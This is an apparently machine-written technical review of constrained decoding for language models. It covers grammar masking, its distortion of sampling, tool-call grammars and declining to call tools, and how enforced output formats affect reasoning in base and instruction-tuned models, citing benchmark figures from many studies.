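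Lew and colleagues say the correction takes about as much computation as beam search, which also keeps several partial outputs at once. But the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the conditional and masked distributions, so the correction needs the most computation where masking distorts the distribution most. When Loula and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct write database queries, accuracy was 53.1% without a grammar, 55.9% with masking and 59.7% with ten weighted particles. Resampling did not improve accuracy on this task. They describe the gains from correcting the weights as modest and suggest that masking distorts code-like output less than prose.

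A newer method, SHIM (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Parser Already Knows*), learns the correction in advance. It draws 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar and records the grammar engine's state at every token and whether the finished output was valid. A small model learns to predict c from that state and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the prediction to each allowed token's score. It came four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking did and took at most 1.25 times as long. In the same tests, ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking and ended up further from that distribution.

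Özgü and colleagues also timed two other samplers in a small pilot. One uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, the approach of *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). This method generally starts from one output and repeatedly proposes changes to it. It took between 2.4 and 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output. The other, CARS, learns from rejected attempts and took about four times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output.

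SHIM has two drawbacks for tool calls from base models. If nearly all of the 1,000 free outputs are invalid, it has little to learn from. It also needs training for every new grammar, which is awkward for agents whose tools change from one request to the next.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the grammar. This improved constrained greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average, with no added inference overhead. But the training changes the weights, so this method can't be used to test an untuned checkpoint.

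### Unusual token splits

A tool's name usually takes several tokens, so the mask often has to allow or block a token before the name is complete. Suppose a harness offers `get_time` and `search`, and the model is most likely to write `get_forecast`, which doesn't exist. The mask allows `get_` because `get_time` starts with it, then blocks `forecast` and leaves `time` as the only continuation. This shifts the probability of `get_forecast` to `get_time`, and the result is a valid call to the wrong tool.

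The grammar can also make the model split text into tokens in a way that was rare in its training data. The earlier weather schema allows "fahrenheit" as a unit. If the model starts with `f`, perhaps as an abbreviation, the mask forces it to finish the word from there, although the tokenizer may normally begin with a longer token such as `fahren`. The word is spelled correctly, but the model's later probabilities depend on an unfamiliar token sequence. A prefill that stops in the middle of a common token, such as `{` where the model would normally write `{"`, causes the same problem.

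An engine that allowed only tokens matching a single unit of the grammar, such as a quotation mark or a brace, would make this worse by blocking the token `"}` and making the model write the two characters separately. Checking tokens byte by byte avoids that, but it still allows rare splits. It is unclear how much rare splits affect tool calls.

Token splits also make it harder to measure feasible mass, the probability a model gives to what the grammar allows. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, restricted small Qwen3 models to a list of tool names plus "None", and counted each name both with and without a leading space. Counting only one form would have overstated how much of the models' probability the grammar blocked.

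### Greedy decoding

Many tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the allowed tokens, so feasible mass has no direct effect here. The grammar changes the output only where the model's top token is illegal. If the top token has a probability of 0.3 and is legal, the mask could block the other 0.7 without changing which token is chosen. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) therefore treats the projection tax under greedy decoding as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee about any single output.

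Lee's results fit this. At temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, the share of first-token probability that the grammar blocked was unrelated to the harm it did below about 0.48, but strongly predicted harm above that point. The threshold is a loose estimate, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.52. Once a grammar blocks half of the probability, the model's top token is quite likely to be among the blocked ones.

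Like masked sampling, greedy decoding chooses each token without accounting for what must follow, and it always picks A in the two-tool example. The spelling of the tools' names can also determine which tool it calls. If a model gives `search` 45%, `get_weather` 30% and `get_time` 25%, the shared token `get_` has 55%, so greedy decoding calls `get_weather` although `search` is the most likely tool. This would happen without a grammar too, but a developer can avoid it by scoring each complete name or by giving the tools names that start differently.

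Beam search also works with masks and looks further ahead, but it favors short outputs. Lew and colleagues found that a wide beam completed "The Fed says" with the single word "no". Any particular long sentence is less likely than that one-word completion, even though the model would usually write a long one. In a tool call, the same bias would favor leaving out optional arguments.

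## Does a grammar make models without tool training better at using tools?

A grammar may improve results even though masking can distort a model's choices, because a harness can't run a call it can't parse. The grammar should help most when a model picks roughly the right tool but gets the notation wrong. It can make the model worse on requests that need no tool.

### Replacing tool training

Zhang and colleagues tested their system ToolDec, which builds a finite-state machine from each tool's documentation, with five models on four benchmarks. Their headline result is for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no special training in tool use. They ran it on two of the harder subsets of ToolEval, a benchmark whose tasks draw on more than 10,000 public web services. Tasks in these subsets need more than seven tools on average.

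ToolEval has two measures. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model reaches any answer within a limited number of steps. The win rate comes from an automatic comparison of the model's answers with ChatGPT's. The table gives both for one subset of ToolEval, with the model using a tree search that lets it back up and try another call. ToolLLM is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on tool calls in ToolEval's format.

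| Model | Tasks with a syntax error | Win rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct with ToolDec | 0% | 52% | 50.5% |
| ToolLLM | 44% | 40.5% | 64.5% |
| ToolLLM with ToolDec | 0% | 50.5% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 57% | 69.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a general chat model with a grammar can match a specialist. It does match on win rate, but ToolLLM reached an answer more often even without the grammar. On the other subset, with both models using ToolDec, Mistral's pass rate was 35% and ToolLLM's was 59%. So tool training seems to teach something the grammar doesn't supply, perhaps how to carry a long task through to an answer.

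The win rate is also an unreliable measure. When Mistral followed a single path instead of searching, it won 41% of the tasks but reached an answer on only 26%, so it must have won some without answering. This may be because ChatGPT reached an answer on only 39% of these tasks.

A model can make a syntax error and still complete the task. On the second subset, ToolLLM made syntax errors on 49% of tasks when it used tree search, yet removing them all raised its pass rate only from 58% to 59%. When it followed a single path, it made syntax errors on 32% of tasks, and the grammar raised its pass rate from 22% to 48%. A model that sometimes gets the format right can recover by trying again, but Mistral got it wrong so consistently that trying again didn't help.

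Zhang and colleagues call all five of their models "base" models, meaning the models to which they added ToolDec. Most had already had some post-training:

- ToolLLM, fine-tuned on tool calls;
- ToolkenGPT, a Llama model with a specially trained token for each tool;
- RestGPT, a set of prompts for planning and calling tools, which they ran on the chat model Vicuna;
- Mistral-7B-Instruct;
- LLaMA-7B, which they describe as instruction-tuned in one place and pre-trained in another.

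The LLaMA release cited in ToolDec was a base model, so the paper's two tests of LLaMA are its closest evidence on models without any post-training. On FuncQA, a set of 68 mathematics problems with 13 arithmetic operations as tools, the grammar raised LLaMA's accuracy from 6% to 13.2%. Syntax errors had affected 19 problems, but removing them gained only about five correct answers. On KAMEL, which treats up to 234 types of factual question as tools and tests only whether the model picks the right one, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 42.4%, compared with 25.4% for ToolkenGPT, which uses trained tokens. The KAMEL result suggests that pretraining already teaches a model a good deal about matching requests to tools.

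ToolDec also shortens the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues checked which change mattered. They ran Mistral and ToolLLM with the syntax rules in the prompt, in the grammar, in both and in neither. Putting the rules in the grammar helped far more than putting them in the prompt, and putting them in both made little further difference. The shorter prompt may still help on other tasks. On a set of Spotify tasks, ToolDec raised Vicuna's score by 15 points, from 20.6% to 36%, even though Vicuna had made syntax errors on only 7.4% of them.

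Zhang and colleagues suggest that tool training made ToolLLM forget other skills. ToolLLM solved 1.2% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, while Llama-2-chat, a general chat model of the same size, solved 23.1%. Llama-2-chat's chat training may explain part of this gap, but a grammar avoids the risk of forgetting because it doesn't change the model's weights. With ToolDec, Llama-2-chat also slightly beat ToolLLM on ToolEval.

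### When training has already taught the format

A grammar corrects fewer errors in a model that has already learned the format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports the company's own tests of how often output matched a complex JSON schema. The older gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%, while gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to follow such schemas, scored 93% without a grammar and 100% with one.

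The rise from 93% to 100% isolates the effect of the grammar because both scores come from the same model. The rise from under 40% to 93% is a looser measure of the effect of schema training, since the two models differ in many other ways. None of these scores measures whether the answers are correct, and OpenAI warns that the values inside a valid object may still be wrong.

The sampling method can also break a format that the model knows. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, studied this in Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. These are diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks, predict all of them at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat. The models covered so far write from left to right. Ordinary masking fails for diffusion models because legal tokens can combine into an illegal sequence.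 If the output must be a two-character number, `1.` and `.1` are both legal, but a model that picks each character independently can produce `..`.

Dang and Ermon's algorithm works backward through a finite-state machine and adds up, for each state, the probability of all the ways to reach a valid ending. It then uses these totals to sample a whole valid sequence. The totals serve the same purpose as Park and colleagues' expected future grammaticality, but computing them exactly is practical here because a diffusion model predicts its blanks independently at each step. A parallel version of the algorithm added 4% to the running time.

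Dang and Ermon tested both models on several sets of function calls. These results are for the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard called "Live":

| Model, call format and decoding | Valid without a grammar | Correct without a grammar | Correct with a grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, JSON, greedy | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Dream, JSON, sampled | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| Dream, Python, greedy | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
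| LLaDA, JSON, greedy | 89.5% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA, JSON, sampled | 84.7% | 56.6% | 63.3% |

Without a grammar, switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1 cut Dream's accuracy from 63.9% to 22.3%. With the grammar, sampling reached 69.0%. Among Dream's valid calls, 74% were correct under greedy decoding and 71% under sampling, so sampling damaged the notation much more than the choice of call. Switching from JSON to Python had a similar effect. LLaDA lost only three points under sampling, so the large drop isn't a general property of diffusion models.

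These function-calling tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Dream and LLaDA. Dang and Ermon tested the base versions only on two kinds of puzzle. In 4×4 Sudoku, the grammar enforced the shape of the grid and preserved the given digits, but did not enforce the rules about repeated digits. Base Dream's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, so most of its failures without the grammar were format failures. In Countdown, where the model must combine three numbers to reach a target, base Dream's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%. However, any model would have scored 100% because the grammar accepted only calculations that reached the target.

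### Deciding not to call

A test that rewards only correct calls can't detect whether a model calls tools too often. Lee checked for excess calls with 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools. Each request appears twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable tools, where the correct answer is "None". The prompt always tells the model to answer "None" if no tool fits.

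A grammar limits which tokens the model can produce, and it also determines where the output ends. To separate these effects, Lee ran exactly the same prompt under three conditions:

1. **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
2. **Stop:** the output ended at the first line break.
3. **Grammar:** the output ended at the first line break and had to be one of the ten names or "None".

Lee ran three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean, translating only the user's request. Each cell gives accuracy under the free, stop and grammar conditions, in that order:

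| Model and language | No tool fits (%) | A tool fits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 → 59.0 → 35.5 | 26.0 → 16.5 → 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 → 44.0 → 63.5 | 18.5 → 6.0 → 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 → 74.5 → 50.5 | 33.8 → 34.0 → 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 → 61.5 → 48.5 | 30.9 → 30.5 → 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 → 57.0 → 48.2 | 12.9 → 66.6 → 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 → 57.7 → 59.7 | 6.0 → 55.2 → 68.7 |

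Compared with free writing, the grammar improved tool selection in every row. But it made the models 9 to 30 points worse at declining to call a tool in four rows, and made no clear difference in the other two. When no tool fitted, the two smaller models named one 17 to 24 points more often than when writing freely.

The stopping rule explains some of the oddest results. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the line break lowered the figure for declining by 20 points and the grammar raised it by 19.5, so it barely changed overall, from 64.0% to 63.5%. For the 4B model in English, nearly all of the gain in tool selection came from stopping at the line break. Its longer answers had named several tools, which Lee's scoring counts as wrong. A developer could get most of that gain with a stop rule and no grammar.

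Lee also found that, compared with the stop condition, the grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. Of those wrong answers, 545 had contained no readable answer, and none was a correct decision that only the scoring rules had rejected. Lee concludes that the grammar makes output readable without improving the model's judgment.

That conclusion depends heavily on one combination of model and language, where 325 of 330 repaired answers had been unreadable. In the other combinations, 220 of 368 had been unreadable, so about 40% of those repairs replaced a readable wrong answer. But the accuracies in the table imply that the grammar also made nearly 1,200 correct refusals incorrect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it improved the models' judgment.

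Masking probably explains many of these losses. If a model was about to write "There is no suitable tool", the grammar blocks the first word. Greedy decoding then takes the most likely remaining token, and ten of the eleven permitted answers are tools.

These models had been through post-training, but Lee gave them plain text to continue, without a chat template, much as a harness would run a base model. With the chat template, the smallest model's share of unreadable answers in English fell from 48.5% to 1.8%, so the grammar would have fewer errors to correct in ordinary use.

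### Leaving room for "none"

Lee's grammar always included "None", which let the model decline to call a tool. If a grammar accepts only the names of a weather tool and a calendar tool, the model must call one of them even when the user asks a legal question, no matter how much probability it assigned to declining.

Adding "None" to the list makes the right answer possible again, but the model still declines less often than it did originally. In English, the 1.7B model's rate of declining fell from 77% to 50.5% even with "None" on the list. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*. Restricting tool names with a JSON schema improved tool selection but made the models worse at declining.

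Lee, Song and colleagues had more success with renaming the tools. Their method, PA-Tool, gives a model a tool's description and samples 32 possible names. It then picks the name with the most close variants among the others, on the theory that the model saw names like it most often in pretraining. On four small models, this improved tool selection on one benchmark by 6 to 10 points. It also improved declining to call a tool on MetaTool by 3 to 17 points. Since PA-Tool doesn't change the weights, a developer could use it on an untuned checkpoint too.

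OpenAI's interface lets a model refuse unsafe requests with a separate message that is outside the schema and that a program can detect. This message is not intended for requests that no tool fits.

A badly chosen grammar can also prevent calls. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe an agent that stopped using its tools when its operators required the final reply to match a JSON schema. The schema's grammar blocked the tag that opens a tool call, so the model could only produce the reply. They solve this by running the tools first without the schema, then applying the schema to the reply.

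### The errors that remain

Even a grammar that lets a model either call a tool or decline to leaves errors in each of the five jobs of a learned format. Most examples in this table come from Dang and Ermon, and the email example comes from Lee and colleagues, who developed PA-Tool.

| Job | Error a grammar can remove | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a call | Describing the right category in prose instead of calling the tool that records it | Calling a tool when the model could have answered directly |
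| Naming a tool | Writing `todo.complete` when the tool is called `todo` | Calling `send_sms` to send an email |
| Writing arguments | Writing `ddirected_by` for `directed_by` | Setting an air conditioner's fan to high when the user gave no speed |
| Stopping | Adding more text after a finished call | Reaching the length limit with the call unfinished |
| Declining or ending the task | Misspelling "None" or the command that ends the task | Choosing a tool when none fits, or ending the task too soon |

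Removing invented tool names doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right tool. Lee and colleagues replaced each invented name with the most similar real one, which rarely improved accuracy on MetaTool by more than a point. A grammar instead lets the model choose among the real names.

Some of the remaining argument errors reflect strict scoring. In one example, the user asked for the weather in Yosemite National Park and said it was in Mariposa, California. Dream gave the location as "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA". The benchmark accepted only "Mariposa, CA", though a real weather service might have accepted either.

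In another case, the user asked for the sales tax on a purchase in San Francisco, and Dream supplied the state but left out the city and county. The schema made both optional, so the call was valid. A developer could require both, but a model that can't identify the county would then have to fill in a made-up one.

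## Do strict output formats make models reason worse?

Strict output formats often make models worse at reasoning, but the token mask usually causes only a small part of the loss. Switching from free text to enforced JSON can change three things at once:

1. The prompt now requests a format, which may change how the model approaches the task.
2. The mask blocks tokens that the model would otherwise have chosen.
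3. The format may leave the model less room to work out its answer before giving it.

The first studies changed all three at once, and much of the later dispute is about how to separate them. Nearly all the evidence comes from post-trained models.

### The first claim of harm

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), which tested five chat models of the time. The models answered in plain text, under a prompt that requested JSON, XML or YAML, or in "JSON mode", a setting that guarantees valid JSON. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions hurt reasoning and that stricter ones generally hurt it more. These are the scores of three of the models on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and on a task of joining the last letters of several words:

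| Model and task | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, letters | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, letters | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |

At least one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, collapsed on the letters task because in JSON mode it always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before it reasoned. A schema that required the reasoning field first would have prevented this.

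Stricter formats weren't always worse. Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON. GPT-4o mini, which Tam and colleagues added later, scored higher on all three of their reasoning tasks when OpenAI's system enforced a full schema than when the prompt only asked for one. On GSM8K, it scored 94.6% in plain text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for the schema and 91.7% when the schema was enforced.

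On classification tasks, JSON mode often helped. When choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini was right 42% of the time in plain text and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format narrowed the possible answers.

dottxt, the company that makes the Outlines library and therefore had an interest in the outcome, replied in a 2024 post called *Say What You Mean*. It objected that the prompts didn't match across conditions and that bad parsing had distorted the scores. Nguyen and colleagues summarize the complaint as one of unfair comparisons.

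The original study's figures give the reply some support. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked only for JSON, but 23.4% when it also gave a schema. Tam and colleagues recorded parsing errors in 60% of its JSON answers on this task, so formatting may explain many of these failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain-text answers scored 43.7% when read with a fixed search pattern and 75.5% when read by a language model. Tam and colleagues therefore used a language model as the parser, but the gap shows that the choice of parser can change a score by more than 30 points.

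Parsing errors can't explain the whole drop in scores, though. On the letters task, only 0.15% of Llama's JSON answers had parsing errors, but its score still fell from 70.1% to 28.0%.

### Requesting a format and enforcing it

A researcher can separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt the same and switching the grammar on and off. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) did this in *The Format Tax* with ten instruction-tuned models, six of them open (3 billion to 32 billion parameters) and four available only through an API. The models answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on four tasks: competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing. On the three reasoning tasks, the schemas had a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

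These are the averages for the six open models on the reasoning tasks, without hidden thinking before the response:

| Condition | Output in a valid format | Correct answer, valid format or not |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by about 4 points, and enforcing it with a grammar lowered them by less than 2 more. Adding a schema description or worked examples to the prompt didn't remove most of the loss.

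Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format separately and found a statistically significant effect in 39. The request had an effect in 36 of these and the grammar in 15. The grammar was the only cause in 3 of those 15 and added to the effect of the request in the other 12.

The averages also hide some large effects. When the models answered MATH-500 in JSON, enforcing the format increased the loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3 32B, from 9.1 to 15.6 for Qwen3 8B, and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3 3B. For the other three open models, it changed the loss by at most 3.5 points.

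Lee and colleagues didn't measure performance with a grammar but no mention of the format in the prompt, because this combination produced incoherent output. That condition matters a great deal for untuned checkpoints. The small average loss in performance from the mask therefore applies only when the prompt has already raised feasible mass, the probability the model assigns to allowed tokens.

Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if its format was broken, which is a sensible way to measure reasoning but not tool calls. If valid outputs were as likely to be correct as invalid ones, about 32% of outputs would have been both valid and correct when the model was only asked for the format, compared with about 51% when a grammar enforced it. This rough estimate suggests that a grammar can slightly reduce accuracy while greatly increasing the number of answers that software can use.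 Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where the format is part of what makes an output correct.

### Closed models

Three of the four API models did slightly better with a requested format than in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. The newer models' training may have included more structured output, but their developers haven't published enough to confirm this.

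GPT-5.4 nano also provides the clearest example of harm from a grammar. Its MATH-500 score fell by 59 points with an XML grammar, but by less than 3 points with the same request and no grammar. With the XML grammar, it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its score didn't fall with a JSON grammar. On one prompt with an XML grammar, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model for JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars. If so, the harm from a mask depends on the model's post-training as well as on the grammar.

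### Room to reason

Structured formats often shorten a model's answer. In about 110,000 comparisons by Lee and colleagues, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong in a structured format. This share was lowest when the two outputs were about the same length and exceeded 40% when the lengths differed most in either direction. The pattern was nearly the same with and without a grammar, so the grammar's mask probably didn't cause it.

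Two methods that let the model work out its answer before formatting it recovered most of the loss. In the first, the model answered in free text, and a second call put the answer into the required format. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the second, the model thought in a hidden scratchpad before producing the structured output. This improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

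The second call may have changed some answers as well as their format. On GPQA, four of the six open models scored 4 to 8 points higher after reformatting than with their original free-text answers. The model may have corrected mistakes, since the second call included the question again, or the new format may have made correct answers easier to extract.

Writing quality also fell when five models had to write in LaTeX. Their scores dropped by 5 to 16 points, and removing the markup before judging made little difference. Using a second call for reformatting reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7 points, and having the models think first didn't eliminate it.

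Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formats do harm when a task already takes most of a model's ability. The study covers closed, post-trained models. It controls for the length of the prompt, since a request for JSON usually contains more instructions than "think step by step". One prompt described a long JSON schema with fields for understanding the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach and checking each step. Another requested the same content in ordinary prose. On 100 hard competition problems, the scores were:

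| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which it hit on 49% of its JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below its free-text score. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and a larger limit raised its score by only about 2 points. Fan concludes that producing the format and solving the problem compete for the same limited capacity. That would explain the result, but the experiments measure only the models' outputs, so they can't show this directly.

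JSON itself did little harm. With a shorter schema that had a single reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free text in the same set of runs. GPT-4o mini scored 58.3%, compared with 59.0%. Lee and colleagues used a simple schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens, which also explains why they found no loss for Haiku 4.5.

Removing the reasoning field can be far more harmful. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text and 17.0% with a schema that asked only for the answer. GPT-4o mini fell from 60% to 10% when Fan forced it to submit its answer through a function call, because it wrote the arguments without any separate reasoning. When the function call was optional, it made one on 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. A harness that makes every turn a tool call could therefore make a model look much worse at mathematics than it is.

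Fan disputes that the strongest models are immune. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, though that difference isn't statistically significant on its own. The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected is also weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the API service, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so a real effect of the format is hard to rule out.

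Fan also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Similarly, JSON changed no model's GSM8K score by more than 4 points in Fan's results. If formats matter mainly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, a study with many easier tasks would find few effects.

A format can also get a model to reason when it otherwise wouldn't. In Lee and colleagues' free-text condition, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles, and a required reasoning field prevented this. In Fan's tests, JSON raised Haiku's score on law questions by 15 points, perhaps because the fields made it consider each option, but lowered its physics score by 13.

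### Small models

Models with little ability to spare should suffer most if Fan is right. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models below 3 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5 family and SmolLM2 1.7B, on 1,000 short synthetic problems. The main comparison was between a prompt that requested JSON and a grammar that allowed only an answer field:

| Measure | JSON requested | Answer-only schema enforced |
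|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong-but-valid output | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The loss of 8.7 points in correct answers shrinks to 1 point when only usable answers count. But the errors became harder to detect, because nearly all the bad outputs looked valid with the grammar, whereas a parser would have rejected many of them without it.

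The grammar improved SmolLM2's results, because that model rarely produced usable JSON from the prompt alone. But the score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the loss isn't limited to the smallest models.

These results reflect both the mask and a schema with no field for reasoning. In a smaller test of four models, Ray added that field. The models answered correctly 31.5% of the time when the prompt requested JSON, 26.8% with the answer-only schema and 36.5% with a schema that included a rationale. A grammar still constrained the models in the rationale condition, which suggests that much of the harm came from the missing field.

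### When a mask can't reduce accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that a suitable grammar can't reduce accuracy. Their theorem holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed and assumes that the correct answer satisfies the grammar. If the grammar also blocks a token that the model might have chosen while generating that answer, masking makes the answer more likely. Some wrong answers may gain more, but the added probability comes from blocked outputs, not from the correct answer.

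The argument also holds without fixed reasoning, as when the model reasons inside a JSON field and the mask could change that reasoning. The same rescaling applies to the whole output, reasoning included, so every complete output that the grammar allows becomes at least as likely as before. If the scorer accepts only outputs that the grammar allows, masking can't reduce expected accuracy.

The assumption that the correct answer satisfies the grammar is more fragile, because a model can write the same answer in many ways. Chat models often wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers that sets code apart from ordinary text. Suppose a grammar requires JSON without a fence, and a model would otherwise produce these outputs:

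| Output | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct JSON in a code fence | 50% | 0% |
| Correct JSON without a fence | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong JSON without a fence | 40% | 80% |

The mask would lower measured accuracy from 60% to 20% if the scorer accepted fenced JSON, but raise it from 10% to 20% if the scorer rejected fenced JSON. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that accepting fenced answers breaks their assumption unless the grammar allows fences too. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers in any format, so the theorem doesn't rule out the losses they found.

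Nguyen and colleagues tested the theorem on open models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and the required format the same. Their strict scoring rejected JSON wrapped in code fences. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without a grammar and 86.7% with one, because only 0.2% of its unconstrained outputs parsed. Qwen3.5 9B, whose outputs parsed 98.2% of the time with or without a grammar, rose only from 91.2% to 91.9%. Most of the large gains therefore came from fixing format failures.

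Their tests also show that asking a model to reason inside a JSON object can lower its score, whether or not a grammar enforces the format. On the letters task, SmolLM3 3B scored 0.2% with or without the grammar when it had to reason this way. It scored 53.6% when it reasoned in free text and gave only its answer in JSON.

Some of the gains came from grammars that contained information about the answer. After reasoning in free text, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on the letters task, and enforcing JSON for the final answer didn't change that. Requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The stricter grammar blocked the closing quotation mark after three letters, so the model produced "oyaa". Such a rule makes a product more reliable, but it gives the model part of the answer in a test.

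### A tool call that went wrong

Ray's test of calendar calls produced the result that looks worst for masking. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received 200 requests to schedule a meeting, each with the date, time, length, attendee and topic. It only had to copy these details into a tool call, so the format had little reasoning to disrupt. Every call was valid in both conditions, but 91.5% were correct with a prompt that requested JSON, compared with 48.0% with an enforced schema.

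In 102 of the 104 failures under the schema, only the meeting length was wrong. One call booked 180 minutes instead of 30. A calendar would accept that call, and a harness that checked only the format would miss the error.

The mask alone seems unlikely to have caused this, because the correct calls in the unconstrained run already satisfied the schema. If the prompt and sampling settings were the same and the grammar accepted everything the schema allows, masking couldn't have made those calls less likely. Under greedy decoding, it would have left them unchanged.

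Something else probably differed between the two runs. The engine may have enforced a field order or spacing style that the schema doesn't require. The prompts may also have differed. Ray's published template doesn't name the six argument fields, yet every unconstrained call used their exact names, including `duration_minutes`. A small model is unlikely to guess them in all 200 calls, so the unconstrained run may have had a fuller prompt than the template shows.

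The serving software is another possible cause. SmolLM2's score on the answer-only test changed when Ray switched from vLLM to SGLang, another serving engine. Ray didn't repeat the calendar test on a second engine. Running the same prompt with and without the grammar, and saving the model's token probabilities at the duration field, would show whether the mask was responsible.

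## Do base models respond to constraints differently from instruction-tuned ones?

Base models depend much more than instruction-tuned ones on a prompt that matches the grammar, which is the clearest difference in how the two respond to constraints. The evidence doesn't support the claim that a grammar helps base models and harms tuned ones.

The most direct comparison comes from Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*. They tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: five base models, a tuned version of each, and the tuned Phi-3. The Outlines library enforced a JSON format, and all models used greedy decoding. Schall and de Melo conclude that base models "often benefit" from constrained decoding, while tuned models often get worse at generating text and stay stable on classification. They used these tasks:

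- SQuAD, a set of reading questions about short passages, with nine worked examples in the prompt;
- SQuAD Advanced, in which the model answers several such questions in one JSON object;
- IFEval, a set of requests with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding certain punctuation;
- FActScore, which measures the factual accuracy of biographies, and an advanced version that also asks for the person's birth year, birthplace and occupation;
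- MMLU and TruthfulQA, two multiple-choice tests.

The table shows SQuAD scores and the share of IFEval instructions followed under strict scoring. Each cell gives the percentage without the constraint, then with it.

| Model | SQuAD, base | SQuAD, tuned | IFEval, base | IFEval, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 → 59.6 | 75.1 → 72.7 | 3.2 → 28.7 | 84.1 → 52.6 |
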